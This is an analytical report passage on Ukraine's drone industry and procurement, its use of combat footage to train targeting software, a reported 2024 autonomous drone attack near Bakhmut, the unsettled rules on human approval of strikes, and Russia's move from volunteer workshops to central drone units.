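The FPV drone has gone through every step from improvisation to mass supply. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes how soldiers and volunteers built the first ones from commercial parts after the invasion and improved them through repeated combat use. Unit workshops still work this way. According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, the workshops replace video transmitters, test other controllers and adapt to Russian jamming every week.

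Ukraine's drone sector made a net loss of more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre. In 2023 it made a net profit of over 4.6 billion on revenue of more than 44 billion, helped by state grants, ministry orders and partnerships with volunteer organisations. Donors still contribute. *$1,000,000 Raised for the Drone Line* (2026), published by the government's fundraising platform UNITED24, reports that brigades had spent the money on interceptors, ground robots and jammers. But that sum is a thousandth of what units ordered through the state's online marketplace in its first year.

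Official approval used to be the slowest step. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said in late 2022 that approving one or two drones had taken up to two years. After a first reform, the ministry approved seven Ukrainian models in 30 days, according to Egypt Independent. The earliest drone-specific rule among the governing documents the ministry lists is a March 2023 resolution on buying Ukrainian-made drones and jammers, 13 months after the invasion. In October 2023 a simplified procedure, which the ministry used for several FPV models, cut approval from months to days, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023). By then manufacturers had submitted 354 products of all kinds, of which the ministry had approved 108 and was still studying 199, according to Mind.ua's *It started working*. The time limit for approving new weapons in general fell to 20 days that November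 and to 10 days in May 2024.

The Ministry of Defence approved 60 Ukrainian drone models in 2023, according to Ukrinform's *Over 140 new models of drones have been authorized for operation*, and over 550 in 2025, according to the ministry's *In 2025, Ministry of Defence authorized over 1,300 new weapons*. State orders also grew. Between January and July 2025, the ministry's Defence Procurement Agency signed drone contracts worth 99.3 billion hryvnias, or roughly $2.4 billion.

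The time from first use to official adoption varies widely. The ministry approved FPV drones under the simplified procedure 20 months after the invasion, while the TFL-1 guidance module was adopted at most four months after a brigade's first reported use. Delta, the army's shared digital map of the battlefield, took ten years. According to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), the volunteer group Aerorozvidka developed it in 2015 and commanders used it in the defence of Kyiv in 2022, but the armed forces formally introduced it at all levels only in August 2025. Delta works only if many headquarters and units change how they report and plan, which is harder for an army than adopting a new drone.

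When Russian drones appeared on radio frequencies between 500 and 600 MHz, Ukrainian firms needed two to three months to get new jammers to the front, according to KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics. The paperwork now takes less than a month, with ten days for approval and about two weeks for an order, so design, testing and production probably account for most of the delay.

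### Brave1 and purchases by units

Brave1, a state programme launched in 2023, links soldiers with engineers. It gives grants, runs hackathons and arranges for manufacturers to test inventions with frontline units. In 2025 it paid out more than $60 million, up from roughly $40 million in 2024, and supported over 600 companies. The average of about $100,000 per company is enough to build a prototype but not a factory. The grants let firms try ideas before any unit is ready to order them.

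Units order through Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of about 1,800 items. They pick a product, the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contract with the manufacturer, and the digital platform DOT-Chain Defence handles the supply. Items in stock arrive in about eight days, according to Mukhina (2026) in Euromaidan Press. Since August 2026, units have also been able to order drones built to their own specifications.

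The marketplace received $1 billion in orders in its first year, which ended in summer 2026, and delivered about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic systems to more than 400 units. By 11 November the total had passed $2 billion. If both figures count the same kinds of purchases, the second billion took about three months.

Manufacturers now have to satisfy the crews who fly their products as well as the officials who sign for them. This rewards quick repairs and useful updates, but it also favours brands that pilots already know, because a crew under fire has little reason to risk an untested one. The ministry planned to put 70 percent of its 2026 drone purchases through DOT-Chain Defence, so units' preferences now direct a large part of the state's drone spending.

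### Points for confirmed strikes

The Army of Drones Bonus programme awards units points for hitting targets, which they can spend on equipment in the marketplace. Ukrainians call these points ePoints. To earn them, a crew uploads video of a strike to Delta, and specialists at Brave1 check it. The purchases supplement central supply. By April 2026, 95 percent of drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

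The ministry steers the units by changing the rates. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, lists the main changes:

| Date | Change | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Double points for hitting Russian soldiers | Russia was using more small infantry assault groups |
| March 2026 | "Innovation multiplier" for new ways of using uncrewed systems | Helps the ministry find and spread effective tactics |
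| April 2026 | A drone operator earns twice as much as an infantryman | Directs crews towards Russian drone teams |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone earns five times as much as a propeller-driven one | Encourages units to intercept the faster drones |

The innovation multiplier gives a unit a reason to report a new method, so the method can remain in use after the unit leaves. In Helmand, British army units could take their methods with them when they left.

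Other incentives are less helpful. A strike is easy to film, but a week spent scouting or holding a trench leaves little for a verifier to count. The ministry has tried to widen the scheme by adding points for supply runs by ground robots, and in March 2026 it included snipers, small air-defence units and army aviation. Units that score well can buy more equipment and score again, while units in quiet sectors fall behind. Published rankings add to the competition. A crew may also choose a target that earns more points over one that matters to neighbouring units.

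The scheme also encourages automation by awarding an extra point for a kill with a guided drone. By November 2026 National Guard units had accumulated over 1.7 million points worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That makes a point worth about $115, roughly half the earlier estimate of 10,000 hryvnias. At this value the bonus covers the cost of the guidance module if a crew gets a kill on about one launch in three, rather than one in six. The incentive is weaker than it first appeared, but it still favours guidance.

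### A separate drone branch and an AI centre

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. The branch is still growing. *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) reports from unofficial sources that Ukraine was forming the 446th brigade soon after the 445th. Ordinary infantry brigades and the National Guard keep their own drone units. The new branch's main effect may be on careers, because a drone pilot can now hope to command a drone brigade. Rosen linked this kind of promotion path to successful peacetime innovation.

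The ministry founded the Defense AI Center "A1" in March 2026 with British support. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command, and expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, also reports Tsvok's view that AI could eventually outpace the people who now approve its proposals. Brave1 encourages many firms to try different things, while A1 needs firms and units to make their data and software compatible. These aims can conflict, since a common standard makes products easier to combine but may rule out an unusual design that works.

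### How combat footage becomes training data

The videos that earn points also help train target recognition software. Crews upload their footage to Delta, annotators label what the frames show, and developers can then train a model for one task. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka explains in CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* that a model for an interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shahed attack drones from different angles and none of trenches. Annotators have to keep labelling new footage because Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them.

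Avengers Labs, a training platform from Delta's developers, holds about five million annotated images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones. The related Avengers detection system analyses over 100,000 video streams a month and identifies and classifies 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment, according to a figure cited by KSE Institute. The supply of footage is also growing quickly, as recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October 2026.

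The archive's usefulness depends on what crews film and what annotators label. Crews earn points for footage of enemy targets, and published descriptions of the archive list military objects without mentioning civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. If such examples are scarce, a model will learn to detect a soldier more reliably than to recognize when one should not be attacked.

On 12 March 2026 the government opened the data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. They can train their models on a ministry platform, using annotated photos and videos that the ministry keeps up to date, but cannot directly access its sensitive databases. ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying Ukraine wanted to "increase the level of autonomy of drones" so that they could detect targets faster. In return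 for access, Ukraine expected faster development of autonomous systems and new products for the front.

Partners cannot take the videos away. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that this restriction turns a one-off gift into a lasting relationship, because a partner who leaves loses the new footage that keeps its models current. They also point out that battlefield data loses value as wars change and that synthetic data is improving. The restriction protects the footage better than what a model has learned from it, which the partner can presumably use elsewhere.

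Allies have accepted the terms. Britain made a deal for access to Avengers Labs in August, and 12 of the 92 British companies that applied got in. Denmark followed in November with an agreement for its Defence AI Centre to train its own systems there.

### How many drones, from how many firms

Fedorov says that Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500. A commonly cited figure for output in 2022 is about 5,000 drones, compared with nearly 2 million in 2024 and millions in 2025. Production has clearly grown, but these figures don't all count the same things.

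| Count | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, ministry | 7 in 2022; over 500 by 2026 | Drone manufacturers known to the ministry |
| Firms, KSE Institute | At least 150 in 2025 | Companies active in the aerial drone sector, as a minimum |
| Firms, Phachulia | About 1,500 by 2026 | All defence technology companies |
| Drones, CSIS | Nearly 2 million in 2024 | Drones built in Ukraine |
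| Drones, Phachulia | "Millions" a year | Annual production capacity |
| Value, KSE Institute | $6.3 billion in 2025 | Estimated drone output, without those that units build for themselves |

A firm that has one approved model and sells a few dozen drones may appear in the ministry's total but not in the KSE Institute's, so both totals could be right. The 2022 output figure is harder to use because it may cover only registered manufacturers. If so, it leaves out the volunteers and brigades that were building their own drones at the time, and makes later growth look steeper than it was.

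Growth in the value of output helps to estimate how many "millions" of drones were made in 2025. KSE Institute puts the drone sector's growth that year at 127 percent in one place and 137 percent in another, and output of FPVs, the largest part by number, grew by 110 percent. If prices had stayed the same, output would have roughly doubled from 2024, to about 4 million drones. Competition has been pushing FPV prices down, so the true number may be higher. Brave1 Market's half a million deliveries in its first year, which include robots and jammers, would equal at most about an eighth of a year's drone output.

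### Where the ministry led and where it followed

Ground robots followed a similar path to FPV drones and Delta, where units and volunteers were clearly ahead of the ministry. KSE Institute calls 2022 and 2023 the robots' "period of enthusiasts". The ministry approved nine models in 2023, and by 2025 output had reached $252 million, a sixfold rise in one year. Most of this output was for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. The shortage of soldiers drove demand. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength.

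Some reforms that appear to come from the ministry began in the field. On 15 April 2026 it announced drone assault units, which combine aerial drones, ground robots and infantry, as "a new model of warfare". It also credited such units with gains in the south since February, so they were already fighting before the announcement.

From June 2022 the state offered start-ups grants of up to $35,000, and from May 2024 it offered drone manufacturers 80 percent of a project's cost. It also cut approval times, set the points rates and opened the data archive. Without the state's orders, many of the 500 firms would have had no customer large enough to keep them in business. Phachulia's description of the state as an enabling platform fits the early years better than 2026, when the ministry was also telling units which targets to prefer and planning a common operating system.

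Both sides have left a gap in planning. Weekly workshop repairs are good at countering the latest Russian change, but they do not predict the next one. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front now changes within several months. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, she urges the state to give engineers more attention and to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead.

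### What variety costs

Each of the hundreds of models has its own parts, batteries and quirks to learn. Much of the difficulty arises when units or firms try to combine products. A guidance program may work with only one type of camera or computer, so a drone manufacturer that uses another must rebuild part of its product. Many firms therefore write their own software, which avoids the mismatch but repeats others' work.

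Jamming causes the most serious incompatibility. Jammers without a shared frequency plan also cut the links of Ukrainian drones, and KSE Institute reports that Ukraine lost up to half of its drones to "friendly fire" in 2023. Some suppliers sold cheap jammers that could not stop even a basic FPV drone, and soldiers lost time repairing them. First Deputy Defence Minister Ivan Havryliuk acknowledged in Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Defense allocates the largest share of its funds* that only some of the wide range of drones are effective enough.

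Fast buying has also weakened financial control. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine, the state audit office, reviewed drone purchases from 2024 and early 2025 and reported in March 2026 that over half of the contracts with domestic manufacturers broke procurement rules. It valued the shortcomings at more than 77 billion hryvnias. This total includes late deliveries and uncollected penalties as well as overpayment, so it does not measure theft. The office's wider review, *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026), found that parliament and government had amended the basic procurement rules 95 times under martial law, and that the state had made more than 90 percent of its weapons purchases, by value, without competition.

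The government has since tied purchases more closely to combat results. Under a March 2026 order, the army requests drones based on battlefield data instead of product names that a manufacturer might have lobbied for. In April, four years into the full-scale war, the government adopted a procedure for testing new products in combat. It is meant to end what *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026), from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP), calls their "unsystematic and uncontrolled arrival" at combat units.

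### Does anyone review how autonomous a product is?

The Ministry of Defence's *Only five documents* lists what a manufacturer must submit for approval: a letter describing the product, a test programme, a test report that confirms each declared characteristic, draft technical specifications and the design documents. The manufacturer does not have to state which functions software performs, or whether a person must confirm each target. If a firm declares that its drone finds targets by itself, the approval process treats this as a performance claim that the test report must confirm.

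A reform in early 2026 reduced the state's role further. Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and the state only registers them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, drones and tactical jammers can be purchased on the manufacturer's quality certificate, without additional state oversight. The new combat trials test whether a product is effective, as did the ministry's September 2026 trial of guidance systems. Ukraine's roadmap for regulating AI also excludes defence, according to KSE Institute.

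Article 36 reviews can stay secret, so ministry lawyers may be examining some products outside the approval procedure. Ten days would leave them little time to test how recognition software behaves around civilians. A manufacturer could also use a later software update to remove an approved drone's confirmation step. Unless the ministry requires a new review for such a change, the remaining safeguard is the crew's orders about human approval.

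## The reported 2024 attack without operators and Ukraine's rules on human approval

Ukraine does not check whether a person confirms each target when it approves new drones, so any limit on autonomy has to come from orders, doctrine or criminal law. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker said that his company's drones had attacked without such confirmation in 2024. His account is the most specific public claim that an autonomous weapon has killed people, and the reaction to it showed how little anyone could say about the rule he might have broken.

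### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy is a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who moved into drones, according to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. He co-owns the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026). He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the British magazine published his claim on 10 June in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

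By Kokhanovskyy's account, a team launched ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, neighbouring towns in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024. The drones then switched to what the company called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. If the account is true, these drones were autonomous weapons, because people chose only the area and the moment of launch, and software chose the targets.

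Crews who later flew piloted drones over the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If each drone attacked a different target, three of the ten succeeded. The other seven may have missed, crashed or found nothing. That success rate is well below the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS estimated for guided drones whose pilots choose the target, though a single flight of ten drones is weak evidence. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. Consistent with that guess, the company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

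The armed forces have never announced adopting the mode. Kokhanovskyy gave no price in published remarks, but if each drone cost about as much as a guided FPV drone, the attack used some $4,500 of equipment. It required almost no reorganisation, since one team could launch the drones and another could inspect the result. Regular use would require more, because commanders would have to keep their own troops out of every search area and tell neighbouring units when it was safe to enter.

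The account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in it. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step. News of a successful autonomous attack promotes his products and supports his case for looser rules. But he also takes some risk by admitting to an attack that may have broken Ukraine's rules, so he is less likely to have invented it outright. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't.

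The claim has nonetheless become more definite as others repeated it, though nobody supplied new evidence. Later coverage turned "a couple of soldiers" into two dead Russians. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, calls the event the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat.

### Libya, and why such claims are hard to confirm

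Kokhanovskyy's claim had a well-known predecessor. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that, a year earlier, forces of the government in Tripoli had hunted down General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with armed drones and autonomous weapons. These included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or attacked without an operator. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

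The Libyan claim came from a more trustworthy source but was less specific. The panel had no stake in selling drones, but it described a capability and a campaign rather than a particular attack. Kokhanovskyy gave a place, a number of drones and a result, but no institution backed these details.

Reports from 2023 also suggest that the 2024 attack may not have been the first. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* surveys reports that Ukrainian forces were already using loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that struck without human approval in the last stage. That description could equally fit an autonomous weapon or a drone whose pilot had picked the target before the link failed.

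Other reporting from the war suggests that autonomous weapons were not in regular use. C. J. Chivers wrote in the New York Times Magazine on 31 December 2025 that no weapon had yet appeared that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action (cited in Dasdan, 2026, *The Tragedy of Productivity*). A single unrepeated test does not contradict this, particularly if the drones attacked whatever they saw without ranking targets. Two drone developers in Ukraine's National Guard made a similar distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. "Jack" said that autonomy existed only in single tasks, such as tracking and terminal guidance. "Walrus" said that both sides already had the means to go further but seldom used them, and expected adoption to grow within 18 months.

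Autonomous attacks are hard to confirm, partly because of how the drones work. Mako points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and whatever the drone recorded is usually lost when it explodes. From outside, an autonomous attack looks the same as a piloted one. The crews who inspected the area near Bakhmut saw a damaged truck, but they could not be sure what had damaged it because the front was under constant fire. Recovered wreckage helps more, as with the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, but only if the memory survives and investigators can read it. The people who know what happened also have motives to distort it, since a manufacturer gains from claiming autonomy and a government that has promised human control gains from denying it.

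### What Ukraine's rule is, and where it is written

Sources give conflicting accounts of Ukraine's rule on human approval, sometimes within a single article. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of interception, but later says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage. Mako reports a broader ban on any use of AI in that stage, which cannot be right as written because the ministry itself recommends terminal guidance systems for purchase.

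None of these accounts includes the order that contains the ban, the date it took effect or the body that enforces it. Without a date, it is unclear whether the 2024 test broke the rule or came before it. Officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke also said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so the companies are evidently under some restriction.

Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's AI centre A1, told AP (2026) that the aim was efficiency on the battlefield, not "100% autonomy". The ministry's summary of that interview, *Artificial intelligence will accelerate and enhance decision-making on the battlefield*, adds that people must keep control over final decisions. The summary states this as policy but cites no document.

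The most detailed text is Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet of guidelines for Ukraine's forces from a Swiss humanitarian organisation. It concedes that the forces lack clear regulations on using such systems, and that this creates a risk of violations. It also identifies the Ukrainian documents that do apply:

| Document | Date | What it covers | Force |
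|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry Order No. 164 | March 2017 | How the armed forces apply international humanitarian law | Binding |
| Doctrine OP 3-0(46) on unmanned systems | January 2024 | Defines unmanned systems, including those that act autonomously | Official doctrine |
| Criminal Code, Article 438 | Not specific to drones | War crimes, whatever the weapon | Binding |
| Geneva Call's guidelines | 2025 | Human control over the choice of target and the moment of attack | Recommended |

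Commanders and courts enforce the binding texts. Every service member must know the law of war and report suspected violations up the chain of command, and prosecutors can bring charges under Article 438. The International Criminal Court provides a weaker check because Ukraine, when it joined in January 2025, declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. These mechanisms address unlawful attacks, such as attacks on civilians, but they do not make it an offence to skip human approval when the drone hits soldiers whom the crew could lawfully have attacked. A commander's order to confirm each target could make that an offence while the order is in force.

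Geneva Call would set stricter conditions. Crews should use autonomous systems only where they know how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can intervene. They should keep these systems out of densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity. Each system should pass technical certification and an Article 36 review before use, and should shut down, return or destroy itself if it loses its link. The test near Bakhmut would not have met most of these conditions, because its drones were designed to work without a link.

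Two provisions of the guidelines are hard to apply. The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, then require people to control both selection and engagement. Taken literally, this forbids the system from selecting and engaging targets on its own. The requirement makes sense only if choosing the area and time of an attack counts as control, which is much the kind of control Kokhanovskyy's team had. The requirement to shut down when the link fails would also remove the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep attacking through jamming. The pre-launch checklist requires the crew to confirm that "the operator retains final decision on engagement", but a superior commander may authorise a launch with points unconfirmed.

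Human approval in Ukraine is therefore best described as a policy that officials have declared without publishing a binding order. Counted from the reported test, the governance lag is about a year if a recommendation counts as the first rule. If only a binding rule on autonomous weapons counts, the lag is more than two years and still growing. If an unpublished order existed before the test, the lag would be negative, and the company or the unit it worked with would have ignored the order.

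### Whether approval under fire means anything

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, called the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" in an interview with UNITED24 Media. He argues that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. He says an operator who correctly agrees with the software pleases everyone, while one who correctly disagrees changes nothing.

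The last step of Hoskins's argument goes too far, because an operator who rightly refuses a strike may save the people in a van. But Hoskins is right that nobody is likely to notice. Ukraine's points scheme strengthens the bias toward approving strikes, because a correctly cancelled attack earns nothing. His argument applies more to a pilot whose screen already shows a box around a vehicle than to the pilot of a TFL-1 drone, who finds the target before the software does anything and so has no recommendation to defer to.

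Having too many targets to review can undermine human approval even when operators are sceptical. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, which examines frontline practice in Ukraine, warns that approval may become a formality when there are more targets than an operator can review and attacks unfold faster than people react. Suppose each drone offers its operator one possible target a minute and a careful look takes 15 seconds. One operator can check the targets of four drones. With eight, the operator must halve the time for each target or leave half of them unchecked. Software that lets one crew run a swarm therefore weakens approval unless somebody also limits the number of drones per person.

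*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that human judgement needs training, time, authority and institutional support, and that a procedural step alone is not enough. A rule based on this argument would specify how long operators have to look, what picture quality they need and how many drones each may supervise. Neither Ukraine's declared policy nor Geneva Call's guidelines set such numbers. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there was clearly a need for clarity. "Human in the loop" can mean that a person confirms each target, watches with the power to stop the attack, or only decides where the drones will hunt for targets.

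Some Ukrainian soldiers want to keep the strict meaning of human approval. Danylo (call sign Kasper), a drone pilot in the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, told War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, that AI may help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat. This rule would allow ordinary terminal guidance but not software that proposes targets. Vasyl, of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, said that nobody should trust algorithms with human lives.

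Advocates of autonomy also make a moral argument. As The Cipher Brief describes it, they hold that a government able to take its soldiers out of danger has a duty to do so. For Ukraine, whose frontline units are badly short of people, this is a strong argument for robots and for guidance. It is a weaker argument against human approval, since a pilot who confirms a target from a shelter kilometres away is already out of the trench. It is stronger when jamming cuts the link or when there are too few pilots for the available drones. Hoskins himself accepts that a state facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has, and that this will always clash with international law to some extent.

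If human approval becomes a formality, civilians may lose protection without anyone deciding to reduce it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes this as a downward drift, in which armies come to accept limited human judgement and let probabilities replace the assessments the law requires. The organisation wants each state to explain in its doctrine how it will maintain the standard of protection.

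### Who answers for a wrong strike

Geneva Call says that autonomy does not remove legal responsibility. An operator is responsible for conducting an unlawful attack, and a commander for ordering one or for failing to act on what he or she knew or should have known. Others who assist may also be liable, and the state is responsible for what its forces do. Mako considers responsibility less clear once software selects the target, because the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state that authorised the weapon might be to blame.

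The law is clearer for an attack like the one near Bakhmut. Someone chose the area, knew that the drones would attack whatever they found there, and launched them anyway. If civilians had been present, that decision could have made the attack indiscriminate, and those who made it would be the obvious defendants. The case would be hard to prove. Geneva Call advises crews to keep mission logs and to store video, telemetry and control commands, but a drone without a link transmits none of these. Investigators would depend on records made before launch that show who set the boundaries and what they knew about civilians inside them.

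Responsibility is harder to assign when an operator approves a bad suggestion. If software marks a minivan as a military vehicle and the operator confirms it within three seconds, the operator may have made an honest mistake, which is usually not a war crime. The commander followed procedure, and the manufacturer took no part in the attack. When approval is only nominal, the person formally in charge can therefore be someone no court would convict.

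The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that accountability gaps matter only if they are larger than those that exist when states use only human soldiers. Soldiers also make fatal mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. It also questions whether anyone can measure the two gaps separately, since human soldiers increasingly rely on AI systems to support their decisions. A pilot who approves a target marked by an AI system fits neither side of Heller's comparison. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* is more optimistic and concludes that armies can follow humanitarian law with AI at least as well as with other modern technology. That may be true of an army with time to train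 its operators and record its decisions, but a crew under fire may not do either.

### Zelensky's warning

On 23 September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly there was a real probability that AI, and not only people, would begin making battlefield decisions the following year. "We need peace before we reach that point," he said, according to RBC-Ukraine. He also urged world leaders to slow the development of weapons designed to harm people. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, software already made such a decision in 2024, so Zelensky's forecast is best read as a prediction of routine use.

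Zelensky's appeal fits awkwardly with his government's decision in March to open its combat footage to developers in order to make drones more autonomous. But Ukraine would suffer badly if it slowed down alone while Russia continued. Dasdan adds that a mutual limit on drones may favour one side in a war, so the two sides may not both prefer it. Zelensky asked for a general slowdown and an end to the war, and announced no new limit on Ukrainian weapons. American and Russian diplomats opposed such restraint that month, when they had a provision on human control removed from a UN draft.

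Five days after the speech, 24 Kanal reported that Robert Brovdi, who now commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, had given a similar warning about losing control over military AI. In October, RBC-Ukraine asked arms makers about the speech, and they responded more calmly. The Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, a manufacturers' association, said that the change Zelensky described was already under way. It added that a commander or operator still takes the final decision to fire in most combat systems, which leaves open what happens in the others. Serhii Honcharov, who runs another industry association, NAUDI, said that the battlefield could change greatly within three months, let alone a year.

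Dmytro Sofyna, head of the AI company Winstars.AI, expected reaction time to change first. People now relay information, assess it and make a decision in several stages between detecting a target and acting. An algorithm could make this process several times faster by taking over some of those stages. Human approval is one of the current stages, so the speed gain he describes creates pressure to shorten it.

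The government's timetable for rules is slower than Zelensky's timetable for the technology. The draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, sets a date of December 2026 for a defence AI funding programme and a "Defence AI Factory" to support developers. A working group on the ethics and law of defence AI, with training for commanders and operators, is due by December 2027. The group would develop recommendations, so a binding rule on human approval would still require a separate decision by the defence ministry or parliament.

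## Russia's move from volunteer workshops to central drone units

Russia is the closest available test of whether weapons become autonomous sooner under decentralisation, where units, volunteers and small firms decide what to build. Russian drone crews fight in the same war as Ukrainian ones, face similar jamming and use much the same commercial parts. Since 2024, however, Russia's defence ministry has drawn some of the best volunteer crews into central units, while Ukraine's has let units choose more of what they buy. If decentralisation were the main cause of autonomy, Russia should trail Ukraine, and its progress should have slowed once the ministry began moving crews into central units.

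The fullest account of the Russian side is Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Bondar, who also wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine's guided drones, followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers. Her evidence on how the drones work comes largely from Ukrainian specialists and a parts database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, an agency that has reasons to present Russian drones as both dangerous and dependent on Western chips.

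### Garages and volunteer schools

In 2022 the Russian army had no structured drone training, its supply of drones was unreliable, and many commanders were slow to see why drones mattered. Civilian engineers and volunteers filled the gap. Russians call this loose network the "people's VPK", after the Russian abbreviation for the military-industrial complex.

One of the largest Russian volunteer groups is Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022 as a small team of drone engineers with a training course. It now has centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people on courses that typically last two to three months. Some contract soldiers received only three weeks of army training in total before going to the front. Archangel's engineers also built a counter-drone system and taught crews to use it. Since August 2025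 the group has helped the arms maker Kalashnikov pick independent developers' designs for mass production.

The network's most successful weapon is the Molniya, a fixed-wing strike drone built from foam and plywood in garages. Its use in battle was first reported in May 2024. The state then financed its production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2, so official adoption probably took 16 months at most.

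An early Molniya cost about $300, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated loitering munition, costs roughly $50,000, and Russian forces launched about 400 of them that September. Even if every Molniya-2 had cost $5,000, the month's launches would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets.

Bondar contrasts the Molniya with the work of Kronshtadt, a company that depended on government contracts. From 2021 it promoted swarms in which one operator would direct many drones. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drone, and the wreckage lacked the computing hardware that advanced onboard AI needs. By August 2025 industry observers described the company as heading for bankruptcy. The comparison is unfair to Kronshtadt, which was building large aircraft that take longer to develop and are more affected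 by sanctions. It also sets the company against a garage project that succeeded, while hundreds of others never received state money to expand.

### Rubicon and the new drone branch

In August 2024 the defence ministry set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, modelled partly on Archangel. It absorbed parts of two elite volunteer formations, "Judgement Day" and "Judgement Night", so it began with experienced pilots and tested tactics. Rubicon's crews fight in a sector, work out which methods succeed, and then set up a local drone school to teach standard procedures to the regular units.

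Ukraine pays units in points to report new methods, whereas Russia spreads a method by sending the people who know it.

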